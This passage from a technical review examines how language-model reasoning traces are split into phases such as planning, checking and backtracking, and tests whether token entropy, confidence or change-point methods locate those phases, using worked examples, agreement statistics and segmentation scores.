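| checking | Verify | reflection | mostly Initiating |
| backtracking | no category of its own | reflection | Backtracking |

*ReasonOps* has no class for checking because "let me check" and "let me verify" fall into the same cluster as "let me think". The other two schemes have no class for backtracking. The invented trace counts the numbers divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. In sentence 5, the method gives 8 for the numbers up to 15. The true count is 6, because 15 is divisible by both and should not be counted. Sentence 6 begins "Wait" and rejects the method. Both sentences evaluate earlier work, so both would probably be Verify under Schoenfeld's episodes and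 reflection in *Routes of Reasoning*. Only *ReasonOps* would have a boundary between them, so an algorithm that put one there would gain or lose points depending on the scheme.

### Sentences, paragraphs and splitting rules

Phases can also contain other phases. A model that checks its answer may first plan how to check and then carry out a calculation. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this problem "Plan during Verify" and solve it with two sets of labels. Each paragraph is labelled General, Explore or Verify, depending on its main purpose, and each sentence gets one of the seven finer labels. A sentence that announces how the model will check its answer can therefore be labelled Plan within a Verify paragraph.

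The paragraph and sentence levels put boundaries in different places. Once the model starts to verify an answer, every paragraph of the check is labeled Verify, even if it contains only algebra. At the sentence level, the same algebra is usually labeled Implement. An ordinary hidden Markov model has one state at a time, so to represent both levels it would need a state for each combination of labels, up to 21 in this scheme. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped the paragraph labels to make it easier to compare many models, so their results describe only the sentence level.

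A trace has to be split into steps before the steps can be labelled. Most researchers start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). This rule can split a block of code, a derivation of several lines or a list of cases, and it fails for models that rarely leave blank lines. Wang, Singh and colleagues split at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. They decided against using a language model to split the trace because its boundaries can change between runs and it may alter the text.

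Another approach splits traces at marker words. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) start a new step at words such as "Wait", "So", "However" and "Therefore", and merge pieces of under 100 characters with the step that follows. On 545 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, the rule produced about 62 steps per trace. Banfi and colleagues compared these steps with steps marked by the language model GPT-5 Mini and found that 91.5% matched, while 8.4% should have been split further. GPT-5 Mini had also helped to choose the marker words, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

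The merging rule suits a study of how steps depend on one another, but it can hide short phases. Sentence 6 of the invented trace, "Wait, 15 is on both lists, so simply adding the counts is wrong", has only 64 characters. If another marker follows, the rule merges the backtracking into the next step.

Banfi and colleagues also tried to find boundaries from vectors that represent the meaning of each sentence. One attempt, which was close to offline change-point detection, searched for the segmentation that maximized the similarity of sentences within each segment, minus a penalty for complexity. None of their variants gave stable boundaries. The vectors often reflected sentence length and common connecting words more than the content of the reasoning. Confidence values contain much less information about a sentence than these vectors do, so change-point detection on confidence may well have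 the same problem.

Marker words are a risky reference for methods based on entropy, because they are largely the same connecting words at which token entropy peaks. An algorithm that only detected connecting words would agree well with boundaries based on marker words without recognising any phase. *ReasonOps* has the same weakness, since both its boundaries and its labels come from sentence openings. In one example trace from Lee and colleagues, the sentence stating the final conclusion begins with "Therefore" but has the label Qualifying, which is meant for caveats.

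After a pilot with 20 traces, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng revised their definitions so that an opening word alone would not be enough to label a segment as reflection. In the final labels, 29% of reflection segments contain no word that expresses doubt, and 13% of execution segments contain one. Their labels are therefore a harder and fairer test for an entropy method.

### How well labellers agree

People labelled responses in both Schoenfeld-based studies. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose 38 DeepSeek-R1 responses to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Two of the researchers labelled five responses to refine the written definitions, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. Li, Fan and colleagues labelled traces from 15 models on nine harder problems, then had GPT-5 label a much larger set.

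| Scheme | Amount labelled | Labelled by | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 915 paragraphs, 3,087 sentences | people | GPT-4.1 matches 80.5% of sentences in a test subset (κ = 0.76) |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 7,067 sentences | people | GPT-5 matches 86.3% (κ = 0.83) |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 410,991 sentences | GPT-5 | as above |
| *Routes of Reasoning* | about 530,000 segments | GPT-5.5 | no comparison with people |
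| *ReasonOps* | 44,662 traces | clustering | three language models match 70–76% of 350 spans |

The symbol κ stands for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

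All these figures compare a language model with either people or clusters. None of them measures how often two people would agree, which would be the natural standard for an algorithm. Agreement also depends heavily on the instructions. Across the whole SAT set, GPT-4.1 matched 44% of paragraph labels and 60% of sentence labels with only a basic prompt, and 74% and 68% with the full written definitions.

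Some of those definitions are hard to guess. A sentence that begins "Let me double-check my calculations" is labeled Verify, but Li, Zhang and colleagues label "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" Analyze, because they regard it as a small check within the ordinary work. They also label some calculations Analyze, although the definition of Analyze excludes concrete calculation. A reader without the list of special cases would probably label both kinds of sentence differently.

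Two models can have similar overall agreement with human labels and still differ widely on a single category. In the second Schoenfeld-based study, GPT-4.1 agrees with the human labels 86.1% of the time and GPT-5 86.3%. But in the detailed error counts, people marked 1,148 sentences as Verify, while GPT-5 marked 1,249 and GPT-4.1 marked 855. An algorithm could therefore appear to find too much checking or too little, depending on which model provided the labels. The detailed counts add up to 7,799 sentences, though the study reports 7,067.

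For *ReasonOps*, Lee and colleagues gave three language models each cluster's name, description and 12 most typical openings, and asked them to classify 50 spans from each cluster. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The models matched 76.0%, 71.7% and 69.7% of the labels (kappa between 0.65 and 0.72). Adding three example spans per cluster raised the lowest score to 74.6%. The spans begin with openings like those the models were given, so the models could have classified many of them correctly by comparing the first few words. The test shows that the clusters are recognisable, but is weaker evidence that each has a distinct function.

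The choice of seven phases also depends on a language model's judgment. Lee and colleagues tried every number of clusters from six to eleven and chose the one whose labels agreed best with those of a language model, which was also one of the three later judges. Kappa was 0.69 with seven clusters and between 0.56 and 0.65 with the others. The names are moderately stable. In 30 repetitions of the naming step, descriptions of the same cluster had a median similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for descriptions of randomly mixed spans.

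Disagreement among labellers limits the score we can expect from any algorithm. An algorithm that reproduced the human labels would score only 86.3% against GPT-5's labels. To score higher, it would have to reproduce some of GPT-5's mistakes. Boundaries are harder still to get right, because each depends on the labels of two neighbouring sentences. If GPT-5's errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 74% of neighbouring pairs.

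### How long phases last and what follows them

The segments in *Routes of Reasoning* are sentences or clauses with a median length of 16 tokens. The shortest 5% have at most 3 tokens, the longest 5% have at least 47, and the maximum is 125. A phase can span several segments with the same label, so phases are somewhat longer than segments on average, but planning and reflection often last only one sentence. In one trace of 1,494 tokens, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng counted ten planning sentences and seven reflection sentences, most of them in repeated rounds of checking after the answer.

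Backtracking is short as well. In *ReasonOps* it almost always lasts for a single span, and the next span is most often Initiating, a fresh attempt. Grounding and Constraining have much longer runs. Lee and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,294 cases of backtracking on graduate-level science questions:

| What the model reconsiders | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| a single calculation, fact or claim | 85.4% |
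| a particular case or part of the problem | 12.8% |
| its whole strategy | 1.6% |

Most of what *ReasonOps* calls backtracking would count as checking under the definitions used here, because the model doesn't abandon its approach. The sample includes only spans that start with words such as "wait", so it leaves out changes of strategy that don't start with such a word.

The methods described earlier have trouble detecting short phases. A one-sentence backtrack would look just like the dip at step 3 of the worked series, which CUSUM, offline detection and the hidden Markov model did not flag. Lowering the threshold or penalty would catch more short phases, but also flag more chance fluctuations.

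The order of phases might help a hidden Markov model, which learns how often one state follows another. In the SAT traces, sentences of the same kind tend to follow one another. The most frequent changes are from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze. Li, Fan and colleagues found that loops between Explore, Monitor and Verify most clearly distinguished reasoning traces from the final answers that follow them. Averaged over many traces, reading, analysis and planning are most common early on, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end.

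Individual traces are less orderly than this average. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found that three models working on 100 competition problems typically reached a first answer within the first 8% to 21% of the trace. Between 82% and 88% of the models' planning sentences came after that answer, usually to start another check. An algorithm that divided each trace into an early planning phase, a middle computing phase and a late checking phase would match the average pattern but mislabel most of this planning.

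### Scoring a segmentation

With reference labels, one can score the boundaries, the classes or both. Boundary precision is the share of the algorithm's boundaries that match a reference boundary, and recall is the share of reference boundaries that the algorithm finds. F1 is their harmonic mean. Since a boundary that is off by a few tokens may still be useful, scorers often allow a tolerance. Each reference boundary can count only once. Otherwise, an algorithm could improve its precision by placing several boundaries around the same spot.

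WindowDiff, a measure from research on dividing texts by topic, handles near misses differently. It moves a window along the trace and counts how often the number of boundaries inside the window is wrong:

$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{N-k} \sum_{i=1}^{N-k} \mathbb{1}\left[r_{i,i+k} \neq s_{i,i+k}\right]$$

For a trace of $N$ sentences, $r_{i,i+k}$ is the number of reference boundaries between sentence $i$ and sentence $i+k$, and $s_{i,i+k}$ is the number of boundaries the algorithm places there. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. $k$ is usually half the average length of a reference segment.

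The invented trace is short enough to score by hand. Suppose a hidden Markov model assigns its eight sentences to a high-entropy state H and a low-entropy state L:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference phase | planning | computing | computing | checking | checking | backtracking | planning | computing |
| State | H | L | L | H | L | H | H | L |

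The reference has boundaries after sentences 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The model puts them after 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so it finds four of the five and adds a wrong one. Precision and recall are both 80%.

This is less impressive when compared with methods that ignore entropy. The table includes methods that place a boundary after every sentence, after every two sentences, or at every blank line. The blank lines are assumed to follow sentences 3 and 5.

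| Method | F1, exact | F1, tolerance of one sentence | WindowDiff, k = 1 | WindowDiff, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Every sentence | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Two-sentence segments | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Blank lines | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With exact matching, placing a boundary after every sentence scores slightly better than the hidden Markov model, because the phases are so short that most sentence ends are real boundaries. Allowing boundaries to be off by one sentence gives the hidden Markov model a perfect score and triples the score of the two-sentence segments. WindowDiff ranks the two-sentence segments last with $k = 1$ and first with $k = 2$. The usual rule gives $k = 1$ here after rounding up, because the average reference segment is 1.3 sentences long.

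Scores are less erratic on longer traces, but the tolerance still affects them. In a trace labelled like those in *Routes of Reasoning*, half the segments have 16 tokens or fewer, so with a tolerance of 20 tokens even a randomly placed boundary would often count as correct. A useful report would state the tolerance and use it to score simple baselines too. A baseline of equal-length segments should have as many segments as the algorithm produces, since extra boundaries raise recall. An algorithm that runs on sentence averages can only put boundaries at the ends of sentences, so its baseline should be restricted to the same positions.

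Scoring the classes requires naming the states first. In the example, the best choice is to call H planning and L computing, which labels five of the eight sentences correctly, or 62.5%. Calling every sentence computing would get three right. Given the frequencies in the table, the expected chance agreement is 31%, so kappa is 0.45.

Even with this correction, the score is inflated because the names were chosen to fit the labels. Assigning four sentences to each state at random and choosing the best names in the same way would give an average score of 3.8 out of eight, or 47.5%. One random assignment in seven would do as well as the hidden Markov model. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the names on one set of traces and calculating the score on another.

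## How closely does token entropy follow phases and their boundaries?

Token entropy could reveal phases through its average level within each phase or through peaks at the boundaries. If planning sentences had a higher average entropy than computing sentences, a hidden Markov model could sort them into different states. If entropy rose sharply at the start of each phase, a threshold could find the boundaries, even between phases with the same average entropy.

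### Forking tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", because they think the model chooses between lines of reasoning there. These tokens include connecting words, as well as words that introduce an assumption or definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define".

They tested the idea by changing the temperature separately for forking tokens and for all other tokens, on two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced the scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at forking tokens did not. If the choices at forking tokens were only about wording, lowering the temperature there should have had little effect on the scores, so at least some of those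 choices affect the answer. But a choice can affect the answer without starting a new phase, as when the model chooses which formula to apply or which variable to eliminate in the middle of a calculation.

Wang and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, using only the forking tokens for updates. On AIME 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11 points higher than one trained on all tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, ran a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model and also tested training on a random 20% of tokens. The average score over four benchmarks was 34.4 with all tokens, 34.4 with high-entropy tokens and 33.7 with random ones, so choosing tokens by token entropy was hardly better than choosing them at random. The gains for larger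 models may be real, but they show which tokens are useful for training, and those tokens could belong to any phase.

The pattern of high and low entropy also exists before this kind of training. Wang and colleagues took responses from a trained 14-billion-parameter model and found the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under that model and then under its base model. The two sets overlapped by 87%, compared with 20% for random sets. Much of the pattern may therefore come from how mathematical text is written in general. For example, far more tokens can follow the end of a sentence than the first half of a word.

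### Sentences that mention checking

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averaged token entropy over each sentence that a 7-billion-parameter base model wrote while solving mathematics problems. Sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check" had a higher average entropy than the other sentences. A smaller reasoning model working on code gave consistent results. Sentences unlike anything the base model usually writes also had higher entropy.

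This is direct evidence that one kind of sentence differs in entropy level, but such sentences make up only part of the checking phase. A sentence such as "Let's verify if this is correct" announces a check, which usually follows as ordinary arithmetic or algebra. In the invented trace, the model checks its method in sentences 4 and 5 without using either keyword, so a keyword search would put both in the comparison group.

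Vocabulary could also explain the difference. Sentences that announce a check consist mostly of words, while many other sentences in a mathematical trace are equations, whose tokens tend to have low entropy. A fairer comparison would be with sentences that also consist mostly of words but don't announce a check.

A difference in averages is also a poor guide to how well entropy identifies individual sentences. Suppose that sentences about checking have entropy a third of a standard deviation higher on average than other sentences, and that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. With thousands of sentences, this difference would be highly statistically significant. Yet a random checking sentence would have higher entropy than a random other sentence only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If 10% of all sentences were about checking, and an algorithm flagged the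 10% with the highest entropy, about 16% of the flagged sentences would be about checking.

### Most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens

The clearest figures for any phase concern planning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified planning tokens without using entropy, by assuming that planning phrases recur in many different solutions:

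1. They extracted every sequence of three to five words or tokens from a large set of successful solutions.
2. They converted the sequences into vectors that represent their meaning, and clustered them so that different wordings of the same idea fell together.
3. They counted how many solutions contained at least one sequence from each cluster, and kept the 20% of clusters with the highest counts.

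Every token inside one of the remaining phrases counts as a planning token, and every other token counts as an execution token. The phrases include "let's try a different approach", "we can use the fact that" and "but the problem mentions that", so the category covers drawing inferences and backtracking as well as planning in the narrower sense used here.

Most of these planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that high entropy alone is a poor indicator of strategic function, because many high-entropy tokens reflect choices of wording or details of a calculation.

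The two findings are compatible because planning tokens are rare. Take an invented trace of 1,000 tokens in which 5% are planning tokens and 60% of those have high entropy:

| | High entropy (top 30%) | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tokens | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Execution tokens | 270 | 680 | 950 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

An algorithm that called every high-entropy token a planning token would find 30 of the 50, a recall of 60%. It would flag 300 tokens to do so, so its precision would be 30/300, or 10%. In general,

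$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \, r}{s}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of planning tokens in the trace, $r$ the recall and $s$ the share of tokens flagged. Even if every planning token had high entropy, the precision would only be 0.05/0.30, or 17%. Flagging fewer tokens helps only if planning tokens are also common at the very top of the entropy range.

The phrase list is probably incomplete, since Wang, Xu and colleagues designed it to be accurate rather than exhaustive. Some of the 270 execution tokens might belong to planning phrases missing from the list. If the true share of planning tokens were 10% instead of 5%, and recall stayed the same, precision would double but still be only 20%.

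In this example, high-entropy tokens make up 60% of planning tokens and 28% of the rest, so a method that accumulates evidence over many tokens could eventually distinguish a planning stretch. If CUSUM used only whether each token's entropy is high, its score would rise by an average of 0.22 per planning token. At the earlier threshold of 4.6, it would need about 21 tokens to raise an alarm, even if all of them were independent planning tokens. The phrases on the list are only three to five words long, and half the labelled segments in *Routes of Reasoning* have 16 tokens or fewer, so most planning would be over before CUSUM raised an alarm.

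### Confidence around backtracking

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies the points where a model proposes an answer and then either stops or keeps reasoning. The researchers collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the sentences that propose an answer, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 107". In a test sample, about 89% of its selections agreed with the researchers' labels.

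They then checked whether the next word was "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" or "Another":

| Model | After proposals in mid-trace | After the final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The contrast follows partly from the definitions, because a proposal is final only if the model makes no further proposal. The left column is more informative, since between 38% and 48% of mid-trace proposals are not followed by any of these words, although the model goes on reasoning. The rate also varies with the problems, from around 40% for all three models on GSM8K, a set of school problems, to between 67% and 78% on the AIME.

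Most of these words don't lead to a different answer. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average. In these traces, the "Wait" after a proposal leads to another check of the same answer. This fits the finding from *ReasonOps* that models seldom reconsider their whole strategy.

To measure confidence, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each proposal and computed the expected digit from the model's probabilities. The expected digit was only slightly higher when the model was about to stop. Its rank correlation with stopping was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. These correlations could not have exceeded 0.59 and 0.57, because stopping is a yes-or-no variable and most proposals are not final. In traces that ended in a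 wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was 0.01.

They also measured the entropy of the proposal sentences and found no significant difference between mid-trace and final ones. This is the most direct test of whether token entropy anticipates backtracking, and the result is negative. However, each proposal sentence ends just before the word where backtracking would begin, so entropy at that word might still be informative.

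Whether token entropy can distinguish mid-trace proposals from final ones depends on how the probabilities of backtracking words are distributed. If a backtracking word has a 60% chance of following every mid-trace proposal, the choice between such a word and anything else contributes 0.67 nats to the entropy of the next token. After a final proposal, where the chance is 1.6%, the same choice contributes 0.08 nats, so entropy would easily distinguish the two. But the model could instead be nearly certain each time, with a 99% chance of backtracking after six in ten mid-trace proposals and a 1% chance after the rest. The choice would then contribute only 0.06 nats, about the same as after a final proposal. Backtracking words would be just as frequent overall in both scenarios, so the published frequencies fit either one.

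Confidence and backtracking seem to be connected inside the model. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between proposals with high and low stated confidence. Subtracting this difference at the end of a proposal raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22 to 0.34. Sentence entropy seems to be a poor measure of whatever this intervention changes. The link is also incomplete, since in some traces the model writes about how long it has already spent and settles for an answer without expressing confidence in it.

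### Entropy marks a possible turn, not an actual one

At a boundary, the level of entropy within each phase no longer matters, only what happens at the token where the new phase begins. Here token entropy and the probability of the written token can disagree. Take the four-token distribution from the start of sentence 4, in which "So" had a probability of 0.70 and "Wait" 0.08, and compare it with two distributions that give a single token 0.97:

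| Token written | Its probability | Token entropy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.70 | 0.85 | carries on |
| "Wait" | 0.08 | 0.85 | turns back |
| "So" | 0.97 | 0.17 | carries on |
| "Wait" | 0.97 | 0.17 | turns back |

In the first two rows, entropy shows that the model could have turned back, but not whether it did. The probability of the written token distinguishes the two cases because turning back was the unlikely choice. When the model is nearly certain to turn back, both numbers are the same as when it is nearly certain to carry on, so neither series shows the boundary, even though a reader would see it at once from the word "Wait".

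*ARES* points out that words like "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they signal a major shift in the reasoning. The average entropy of "however" is still among the highest of all words, but an entropy threshold would miss the places where the word is predictable.

### Methods that cut at uncertain tokens

Some researchers already divide solutions at uncertain tokens, but they do this to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. They need a way to define those steps with little effort.

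*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step after any written token whose probability falls below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that 2% of tokens trigger a cut, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the idea that people spend about 2% of their thinking on deep thought. In the table above, a threshold of 0.5 would produce a cut only after the unlikely "Wait". The new step would begin with the next word, one token later than a reader would put the boundary.

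*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead. Its method, EDU-PRM, cuts a solution where token entropy exceeds 1.0, except at some symbols, such as opening brackets, that would cause spurious cuts. At each cut, it continues the solution separately from each of the two most likely tokens, then always takes the most likely token until the next cut. This produces a tree of solutions whose branches share their early steps. None of the four cases in the table would trigger a cut, because their highest entropy is 0.85.

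Both methods score a step by whether solutions that include it can reach the correct answer. Liu and colleagues complete each partial solution eight times and mark the step as good if any attempt succeeds. The training data are partial solutions with their scores, and no person has to check them.

Liu and colleagues used their reward model to choose among the most likely tokens whenever a language model was uncertain, which raised one model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 38.8% to 42.0% and another's from 25.0% to 28.6%. Their training data cost less than 70% as much to create as the data for two earlier reward models. Cao and colleagues report that their largest reward model judged solutions to competition problems correctly 88.4% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a strong competitor trained on far more data. Branching at uncertain tokens also took fewer tokens than ordinary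 sampling to reach similar accuracy (57.4% with 2,988 tokens, compared with 57.2% with 4,338).

None of these figures measures whether the cuts fall between phases, and a cut can help a reward model without doing so. A score is most informative where a solution can still go right or wrong. If a model is unsure of a digit in the middle of a sum, that digit may decide the whole answer, so a score there is very useful. But the model is computing both before and after the digit, so a phase boundary doesn't belong there. The comparison between EDU-PRM and its competitors also doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts, because the methods generate their solutions differently.

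Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the exact positions matter once a reward model has been trained. They used it to choose the best of 64 solutions, scoring each solution either at its uncertain tokens or at five random positions:

| Reward model built on | Accuracy, uncertain tokens | Accuracy, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 85.8% | 87.0% |

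Scoring random positions worked about as well. Both reward models were trained on solutions cut at uncertain tokens, so the test doesn't show that the cuts were unimportant in training. But it does mean that a good result in choosing solutions isn't evidence that the scored positions are special.

### Where the cuts fall

The positions of the cuts in *AdaptiveStep* are more relevant to phases than its accuracy figures. In mathematical solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, 21% of the cuts fell inside mathematical expressions, which contained only 3.9% of the tokens. If phases consist of whole sentences, as in most labelling schemes, at least a fifth of the cuts are in the wrong place. Another 29% fell at conjunctions, which can open a new phase but can also join two halves of the same thought.

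Only 2.7% of the cuts fell at line breaks, where the model is usually very confident. If the reference labels put every boundary at a line break, as many splitting rules do, the cuts would have a precision of 2.7% under exact matching. A tolerance of one token might raise this considerably, since the model can be uncertain about the first word of a new line even when it is confident about the line break.

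The figures look more promising for program code, where comments made up 19% of the tokens but contained 80% of the cuts. Liu and colleagues classified 91% of these comments as planning the next lines and 9% as explaining earlier ones. Nearly three quarters of all cuts were therefore in planning comments, which suggests that the model is less certain when it plans code than when it writes it.

This may be the best evidence in these studies that confidence differs between phases. But if about 91% of all comments in this code are plans, the cuts favour comments in general rather than planning. A cut inside a planning comment also splits the plan in two, when a phase boundary should come before or after it. A hidden Markov model that used the average confidence of whole lines might make better use of the difference in confidence than an algorithm that cuts at single tokens.

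The threshold also determines how long the steps are, whatever the text contains. If a share $s$ of tokens triggers a cut, the average step has $1/s$ tokens:

| Share of tokens that trigger a cut | Average step |
|---|---|
| 20%, as for forking tokens | 5 tokens |
| 5% | 20 tokens |
| 2%, as in *AdaptiveStep* | 50 tokens |

Cutting at every forking token would break a sentence of 20 tokens into about four pieces. An algorithm that cuts once every 50 tokens would find at most 40% of the boundaries in a trace where the phase changes every 20 tokens. Uncertain tokens also tend to cluster, so some steps are only one or two tokens long and others are much longer than average. A minimum length would remove the very short steps, but a minimum of 200 tokens, for example, would also make it impossible to isolate a one-sentence plan or backtrack.

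### Averaging over a few tokens

*ARES* tries to make entropy less noisy by averaging it over a short window:

$$\bar{H}_t = \frac{H_t + H_{t+1} + \cdots + H_{t+w-1}}{w}$$

Here $w$ is the number of tokens in the window, which starts at token $t$. The idea is that uncertainty at a single token may only reflect a choice between synonyms or punctuation marks, while a real decision about the reasoning leaves the model uncertain for several tokens.

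Suppose one token has an entropy of 1.8 and the next three have zero, while elsewhere four tokens in a row have entropies of 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 on single tokens would flag both places. With a window of four tokens, the averages are 0.45 and 0.88, so only the second place exceeds the threshold. If the 12 tokens after it have an entropy of 0.1 each, a window of 16 tokens lowers its average to 0.29, which is also below the threshold.

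*ARES* compared how well different window sizes detect "reasoning-critical" tokens in models that handle both images and text. Windowed entropy had a higher F1 than single-token entropy, especially at high thresholds. Windows of four to eight tokens worked best, while windows of 16 to 32 tokens weakened the signal. The best windows are more than a hundred times shorter than the 1,024 or 2,048 tokens over which *Deep Think with Confidence* averages confidence. A monitor using them would wait only three to seven tokens for the rest of the window to appear. They could also catch some of the turns that single tokens miss, if several uncertain words follow a predictable "but".

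The comparison supports using short windows rather than single tokens, but it concerns individual tokens, not the boundaries or classes of phases. How well the F1 scores reflect reasoning also depends on how critical tokens are identified. When counting high-entropy tokens in a response, *ARES* includes only those that are in the top 5% by entropy and on a fixed list of words. A GPT model chose the list, which includes "but", "however", "therefore" and "thus" and excludes digits and single letters. Entropy alone evidently let through too many irrelevant tokens, and a method that uses only confidence and entropy values could not apply this word filter.

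### What do high and low entropy mean?

Studies differ on how uncertain models are about mathematical tokens. Wang and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions have some of the lowest average entropies, while in *AdaptiveStep* such expressions contained more than five times their proportional share of the cuts. Both findings can be true, because a type of token can be predictable on average and still supply many of the rare cases in the most uncertain 2%. *AdaptiveStep* also used an older, weaker model, which may well have been unsure of sums that are trivial for a newer one.

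Research on shortening reasoning traces has a similar conflict. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* reviews work in which some researchers discard low-entropy text as redundant and others discard high-entropy text as noise. Both groups report that accuracy barely drops or even improves. Almost none of them ran the obvious control of discarding the same amount of text at random.

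The study added this control for six models from three families. It kept a fixed share of each trace, choosing whole sentences by low entropy, by high entropy or at random, and had the model answer from what was left. Neither low-entropy nor high-entropy selection was significantly better than random. When at least half of the trace was removed, one model kept 78% to 90% of its original accuracy on AIME problems with random sentences, compared with 40% to 79% with low-entropy sentences and 60% to 89% with high-entropy sentences.

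Selecting single tokens gave a different result. Keeping low-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones on mathematics problems, but not on other kinds of problem. The study attributed this to numbers, which carry much of the content in mathematics and tend to have low entropy because few tokens are possible where the context requires a digit. When the study excluded numbers from the selection, low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones.

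This also matters for phases, although the study didn't label any. Computing sentences contain more digits than planning sentences, so a hidden Markov model trained on mathematical traces might find a low-entropy state that matches computing fairly well simply because it detects digits. The model would then also assign a check to the computing state whenever the check consists of arithmetic. In a legal or medical argument, it would have far fewer digits to use.

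## What have change-point methods found in real traces?

The clearest result so far comes from answer entropy, not token entropy. Xu and colleagues interrupted each trace every 128 tokens, made the model answer, and measured the uncertainty in that answer. They began with 100 random problems from a collection of coding, mathematics, science and logic tasks. The three open models they used were a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion.

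In the average curves, answer entropy starts high, drops abruptly and then stays low. Xu and colleagues call the two parts the uncertainty region and the confidence region. Fewer than 20% of the forced answers are correct before the drop, and more than 60% are correct after it. The drop comes later on hard problems:

| | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the drop, easy problems | 33.9% of the trace | 31.0% | 30.0% |
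| Position of the drop, hard problems | 56.4% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Correlation between position and accuracy | −0.45 | −0.36 | −0.26 |

On easy problems, the models thus write about two thirds of the trace after the drop.

The negative correlations mean that traces with a late drop are more often wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the link is strongest for the DeepSeek model because it was trained on a larger model's output and has less robust representations. But with 100 traces, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.59 to −0.28 for the DeepSeek model and −0.43 to −0.07 for the larger Qwen3 model. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Hard problems have both later drops and more wrong answers, so difficulty alone could produce the correlations.

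### What alignment does to the average

Traces differ in length and settle at different steps, so averaging them requires a common reference point. Xu and colleagues lined the traces up at the step where each one's entropy fell most steeply, then rescaled and averaged them. This alignment guarantees a drop in the average, because every trace contributes its steepest fall at the same place.

The rest of the average curve depends on how strongly neighbouring values are correlated. Take series of 100 steps that fluctuate around a constant mean and never change regime. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between neighbours, so that values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi^k$, and let $D$ be the average size of the largest one-step fall. After alignment, the average is $D/2$ above the mean just before the fall and $D/2$ below it just after. A further $k$ steps away on either side, its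 distance from the mean is approximately

$$\frac{D}{2}\,\varphi^k$$

The table gives approximate values in standard deviations of the series.

| Correlation between neighbours | Largest fall, D | Level just after the fall | Level ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The average has only a spike followed by a dip when the values are independent, but when neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, it looks like a step down, even though none of the series contains one. Neighbouring answer entropies are probably correlated too, because the answers depend on nearly the same text.

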